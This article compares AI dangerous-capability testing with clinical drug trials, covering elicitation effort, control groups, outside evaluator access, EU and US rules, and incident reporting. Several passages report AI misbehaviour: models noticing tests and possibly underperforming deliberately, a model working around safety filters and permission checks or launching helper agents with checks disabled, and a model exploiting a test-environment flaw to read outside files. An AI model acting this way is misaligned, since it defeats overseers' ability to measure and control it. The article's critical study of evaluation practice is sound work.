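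Longer reports are an improvement, but they don't show how hard a developer looked for dangerous capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that brings together published test results, rates how completely developers document their tests. The project's paper warns that developers may present a high rating as proof of good testing. A developer could fully document a weak test, such as one in which the model had one attempt and no tools.

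*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, found that most companies published results from either before or after they added safety measures, but not both. Readers need both, because the earlier results show what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting round its safeguards, and the later ones show what ordinary users can do.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Anthropic takes most of its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own results or from public leaderboards. If one company allowed its model ten times as many tokens as another did, the difference in scores may reflect the token limits as much as the models' abilities.

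### A biology exercise without a comparison group

Anthropic gave people up to 16 hours to work on difficult biology and chemistry problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked on one about rare earths. No submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

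Participants also had serious trouble with the software, which Anthropic says was not necessarily caused by the model. The low marks may therefore partly reflect poor software, and a determined group with better tools and more than two working days might do better.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but he objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. Drug trialists normally choose their main outcome and the test for it before they see the data, and the guidelines for randomised trials of AI recommend the same. A developer that hasn't set a cutoff can decide after each test that the score was not quite high enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's judgements have mostly been good, but he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump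 in ability in advance.

The exercise also leaves open how much the model helped, the kind of question a drug trial answers with a placebo group. Thirteen of the 16 people in the virus scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. These are opinions about what would have happened, much like a trial doctor's opinion that a drug caused a headache. A more convincing test would randomly assign some people to work without the model.

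Suppose 40 percent of novices produce a workable plan with a model's help. If 35 percent can do so with a search engine, the model adds 5 percentage points. If only 10 percent can, it adds 30. By the formula used earlier for the invented drug, a trial would need about 30 people per group to detect the larger difference and nearly 1,500 to detect the smaller one. The two groups would also have to differ only in their access to AI. If the AI group also gets better software or extra training, the trial can't show whether the AI or the other support helped.

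Most capability tests have no control group. This often doesn't matter for hacking, because a simulated network won't be breached unless something attacks it, so there is no background rate to subtract. But without a control group, testers have no protection against their own mistakes. In a placebo-controlled trial, most false reports cancel out between the groups, but if testers accidentally give a model too much help, its score rises with nothing to offset the error. Testing a weaker model in the same way only partly makes up for the missing control group.

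Blinding has no good equivalent either, because a model may recognise a test. In Anthropic's automated checks on the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those checks looked for bad behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, but a model that deliberately did badly when it suspected a test would make both kinds of test unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

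### What outside testers get to see

Outside testers have less reason to want a low score, but they depend on the developer for access. Anthropic itself ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.1. It also gave outside evaluators a version of the model trained against harmful behaviour, a version without that training, or both. Google DeepMind promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". In answers published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Google wrote that it may use additional outside evaluators if it needs their expertise.

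In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks as part of its work for Anthropic, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. It couldn't, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. Repeating the test would not have helped, because a test can't measure abilities beyond its hardest tasks.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and could read the model's reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. That is far more than a reader of the system card gets, but METR's findings still depend partly on how much effort Anthropic put into its tests.

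METR receives no payment for these evaluations, but Anthropic can review and edit the summaries before METR approves the final text. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) refers readers to a later assessment, for which it had much more internal information. In that assessment, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

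*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time, which makes their findings less reliable. The paper proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and see its answers, with minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its inner workings and get comprehensive information. METR's access to Mythos 5.1 seems to fall between the two. If developers stated the level of access in every report, readers could at least see which outside tests were superficial.

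### What the rules require

Of the main rules, the EU's code of practice goes furthest in setting out how hard developers should look for dangerous capabilities. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the code, or choose another way, to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission could begin enforcing those rules a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

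Under that chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers should use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. They should at least match the efforts of realistic misusers, for example by adjusting computing time and tools or by training the model further. Google DeepMind has proposed a similar standard. The Code's standard rules out a single attempt with no tools, but sets no minimum number of attempts or tokens. A fixed minimum would soon be out of date, but the standard is harder to enforce without one.

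The code also requires outside evaluation, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can skip it if no qualified evaluator is available, or if the new model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The second exemption rests partly on similar benchmark scores, but both models could look safe because the developer tested them with too little effort.

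The code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define that term. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

American state laws focus more on disclosure. The table summarises two of them and the EU code, with state deadlines from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

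| Rule | Main duty on testing | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art elicitation and, with exemptions, outside evaluators | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours |

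A safety framework is the developer's own account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. A law requiring one resembles CONSORT's advice that trialists describe how they collected data on harms. Outsiders can see and criticise the method, but the developer still largely chooses how hard to test. A company that follows a modest plan may comply more easily than one that fails to carry out an ambitious plan.

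Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much the audits add will depend on whether auditors only confirm that a developer followed its framework or also assess whether the tests in it were strong enough to find dangerous capabilities.

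### Incident reports as passive detection

Incident reports are the AI counterpart of spontaneous reports about a drug already on sale. According to Fortune, by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, in which its agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) misbehaved. A case appears on the list only if someone noticed the behaviour, recognised it as a problem and decided to publish it.

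The 19 published cases can't give a rate without the number of tasks the agents carried out in that time. A million tasks would mean one published case in about 53,000 tasks, and a billion would mean one in about 53 million. Even the right number of tasks would give only the rate of published cases, not the rate of misbehaviour. The cluster in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worse then, that they did more work, or that staff looked more carefully at those months. A company with no published cases may have safer agents or may not be looking for misbehaviour.

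Legal deadlines can shorten reporting delays once a company knows about a serious incident, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The laws also cover only the most serious events, and their deadlines differ, so counts from different jurisdictions may not be comparable.

Systematic monitoring can produce something closer to a rate. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 during internal use and found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single responses from the model), the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks turned off. Unlike the list of 19, this figure has a denominator, but it leaves out any cases the monitoring missed. A tiny share can also be many cases. If Anthropic had monitored 100 million completions, it could have found almost 10,000.

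Incident reports can reveal problems that planned tests missed. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior during hacking tests. One outside partner caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

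### The case for testing or disclosing less

Developers can reasonably object that thorough testing is expensive. Finding people with enough time is often harder than paying for computing, which AISI's hacking attempts showed can be cheap. If all 32 participants in Anthropic's exercise used their full 16 hours, they worked 512 hours before anyone graded the results. A randomised trial large enough to detect a small benefit to novices would take far longer, and might finish after the developer had replaced the model.

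Developers also haven't agreed on when to stop testing for dangerous capabilities. The right amount of effort depends on what attackers could do and how much harm would follow. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of such harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little experience to base them on. A developer that keeps testing until it finds a danger may never release anything, which is a good reason to set a testing budget in advance and publish it in the report.

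Full disclosure could also help people misuse a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. A system card should not include a prompt that makes a model design a pathogen, but the developer can state how many attempts it allowed, how many tokens and days it used, which types of tool it provided and whether it removed refusals. If even this information would help a competitor or an attacker, the developer can share it confidentially with a regulator or an auditor, much as drug companies give regulators far more detail about side effects than they publish in journals.
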